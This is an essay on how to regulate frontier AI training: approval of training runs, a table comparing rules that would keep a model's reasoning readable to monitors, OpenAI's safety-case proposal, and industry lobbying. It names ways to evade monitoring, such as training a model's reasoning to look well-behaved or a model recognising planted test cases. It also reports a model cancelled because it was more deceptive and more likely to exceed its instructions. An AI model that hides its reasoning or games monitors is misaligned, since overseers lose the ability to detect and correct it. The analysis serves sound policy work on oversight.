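Under current AI laws, only the European Commission can stop a model, and mainly once it is on the market. American regulators have no such power, so deference to developers can't rest on it in the United States.

Even a regulator with full powers could rarely intervene during an incident. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes. A report filed within New York's 72-hour deadline would come far too late for a regulator to step in. A government that wants to prevent harm from such incidents has to impose conditions before the model runs.

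*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests regulating frontier training runs in stages. Developers would first notify the government of a planned run. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval, as some rocket launches and dangerous biological experiments do. Governments could deny uncooperative companies the large concentrations of advanced chips they need, which is a much more credible threat than a $1 million fine.

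Belfield expected little extra burden, because only a few companies did frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. New versions now come much faster, so a regulator that had to approve every run might become a bottleneck or start approving them automatically. It could instead approve a company's training facility and procedures, and require a new application only when the company changed them significantly or trained a much more capable model. Ritchie and colleagues propose a more flexible, principles-based regulator for the UK, but it too would need a way to stop a company that ignored the principles.

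### One practice written as four rules

Hidden reasoning shows what a regulator gains and loses with each kind of rule. The percentages and date in this table are invented.

| Kind of rule | What it might require | How to verify it | How to evade it | How to update it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology mandate | Never show a model's reasoning to a grader that affects its training | Inspect training code and records | Shape the reasoning in some other way | Amend the rule if models reason differently |
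| Performance standard | A monitor must catch 95 percent of planted misconduct | Run the test on the finished model | Train the model to do well on the test | Replace the test cases regularly |
| Management-based rule | Assess threats to readable reasoning, write a plan and follow it | Compare the plan with records | Write a vague plan, or weaken it later | The developer revises the plan |
| Technology-forcing rule | By 2029, a monitor must catch 99.9 percent of misconduct, even if the model writes no reasoning | Use a test that researchers may still have to invent | Miss the deadline along with everyone else | Move the date, or charge for late compliance |

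The mandate is the easiest to verify, because an auditor can search the code for places where a grader receives the reasoning. An auditor who looked in the right place would also have caught an accident like Anthropic's. But a developer could comply and still make the reasoning misleading, for example by first training the model on examples in which its reasoning always sounds well-behaved. The mandate will also offer no protection if future models stop reasoning in readable text.

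The performance standard deals with both problems because it covers the result, however the developer affects it. The number of test cases needed is also manageable. By the 3/n rule, a regulator could show that a monitor missed fewer than 5 percent of cases by running 60 independent cases without a miss. Showing a miss rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 cases, which is a lot of work but far quicker than waiting centuries for reactor accidents. However, planted misconduct may not resemble real misconduct, and a model may recognise it, so the results show only that the monitor works on cases like those in the test.

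A management-based rule adapts most easily and may be most valuable for finding threats that the regulator hasn't thought of. It is also the easiest to weaken, because the developer writes the commitments that an auditor holds it to. A technology-forcing rule would do the most to encourage research into monitoring that works without readable reasoning. But the carmakers of the 1970s at least had a measurable target, while AI developers may reach their deadline before anyone can measure whether they have met theirs.

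The best rule for now would probably be a narrow mandate with an exception. Developers would have to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning unless they could show that another method kept the reasoning equally useful to monitors. They would also have to disclose accidental exposure and let an outsider test the monitor. The rule would require little sacrifice, because major developers already claim to value readable reasoning, and it would put the burden of proof on any company that wanted to use another method.

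### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

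The documents would cover the model's training, its isolation and the monitoring of its behaviour. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone else on the team would then write a dissent looking for flaws, and the training team would have to respond. Each senior leader reviewing the case would have a veto. Training would pause automatically if staff did not respond to an urgent alert in time. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

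Several of these ideas address known weaknesses of safety cases. The dissent is a good answer to Nancy Leveson's concern about one-sided evidence. Individual vetoes make it harder for a group to talk itself into continuing. The proposal also covers training, where it is least clear that current laws apply. Mowshowitz doubts that it would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than present practice if OpenAI carried it out.

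*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as support for a decision to deploy a system. A safety case for training must be made before the finished model exists and can be tested, so it has to rest mainly on isolation, monitoring and evidence from earlier versions. It also needs a stopping point, such as a level of ability above which the evidence from earlier versions no longer counts. Without one, the developer could approve a run based on a model much weaker than the one it ends up with.

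The proposal's greatest weakness is that it has no equivalent of HSE. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the company would approve its own safety case. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its internal safety group may review decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Neither the group nor the committee is an outside regulator.

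OpenAI could make some of this enforceable by adding it to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to comply with the law. So far, the framework applies OpenAI's risk assessments to models it has released and to some internal models that might get round oversight. If the safety cases remain outside the framework, California probably can't penalise OpenAI for abandoning them.

There is some evidence that OpenAI will accept delays. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, described this as a normal product decision, and a deceptive assistant is also a bad product. A harder test would be a model that customers would love but whose safety case was weak. Belfield's proposal would have a regulator decide whether such a model could be released, which makes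 it a better basis for law than OpenAI's proposal, provided the regulator had staff capable of judging the safety case.

### Industry influence on AI law

Developers prefer some rules to others, and they can use their money and information to influence the rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies do this. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and 9 control of information. The interviews are evidence of what experts worry about, but they can't establish regulatory capture in any particular case.

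In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. This sequence is consistent with regulatory capture, but Newsom gave a plausible reason for the veto, that the bill singled out models by size instead of by how risky their use was. The industry was also divided, as Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

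New York's case looks more suspicious, because the legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases and an amendment later removed it. Investors and executives in the industry also backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the law's sponsors. But the amendment brought New York's law close to California's, and a governor might want matching rules even without pressure from companies. Records of who asked to remove the ban, and of what state officials thought of it beforehand, would be much better evidence of whether companies influenced the change than the size of the fund.

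The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model developers had better access than other groups to the experts who drafted the EU's code of practice. The drafters may have given developers this access because they needed to know what was technically possible. Even so, a drafter who talks mainly to developers may honestly come to see their current practice as the limit of what the law can require.

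OpenAI has more recently called for stricter regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules based on models' capabilities and would support state laws until Congress acted. Such rules would apply first to OpenAI and its largest rivals, which weakens the suspicion George Stigler might have had that the company was trying to keep out competitors. A national law could also replace stricter state ones, so whether it made regulation stricter overall would depend on what it required.

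The industry may also supply the details. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. This body could spread good methods faster than any legislature, but it could also write standards that almost every member already meets, as the American Petroleum Institute did for offshore drilling.

A proposal to require developers to isolate hacking tests would help distinguish these explanations. Technical uncertainty is a reasonable excuse for not requiring Scientist AI, and legislators might honestly disagree about how to measure deception. But isolation has an obvious purpose, at least one major developer has adopted it for frontier training, and a public incident has shown what can happen without it. If developers lobbied against even this requirement and legislators dropped it without a good reason, capture would become a much more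 likely explanation.

### Where the comparison with chemicals and cars breaks down

Chlorine behaves the same way in every tank, so evidence from one sewage works applies to the next. A new AI model may do things its predecessor couldn't, and a safeguard that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. This makes approval of a named method less reliable in AI, and gives regulators a good reason to reconsider it whenever models become much more capable.

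AI developers can also run a model thousands of times in simulation to measure how often its safeguards work, whereas refinery operators can't cause thousands of explosions to test theirs. If researchers learn to write tests that models can't distinguish from real use, performance standards may work better for AI than they do for rare industrial accidents.

Cost differences between sites also matter less for AI developers. EPA's Risk Management Program covers thousands of plants, but Schuett and colleagues count only a handful of frontier developers, all with the resources to handle some uncertainty about what the law requires. A regulator could discuss each company's method with it and grant exceptions where they made sense.

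Mistakes also have different consequences in AI. A refinery that has replaced its hydrofluoric acid unit can't get the money back. If a rule on isolating AI agents proved too strict, the regulator could relax it and developers could reconnect their systems, though they would have lost time. A failure to protect a model may be impossible to undo. A carmaker can recall cars with faulty airbags, but once thieves have copied a model's weights, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.
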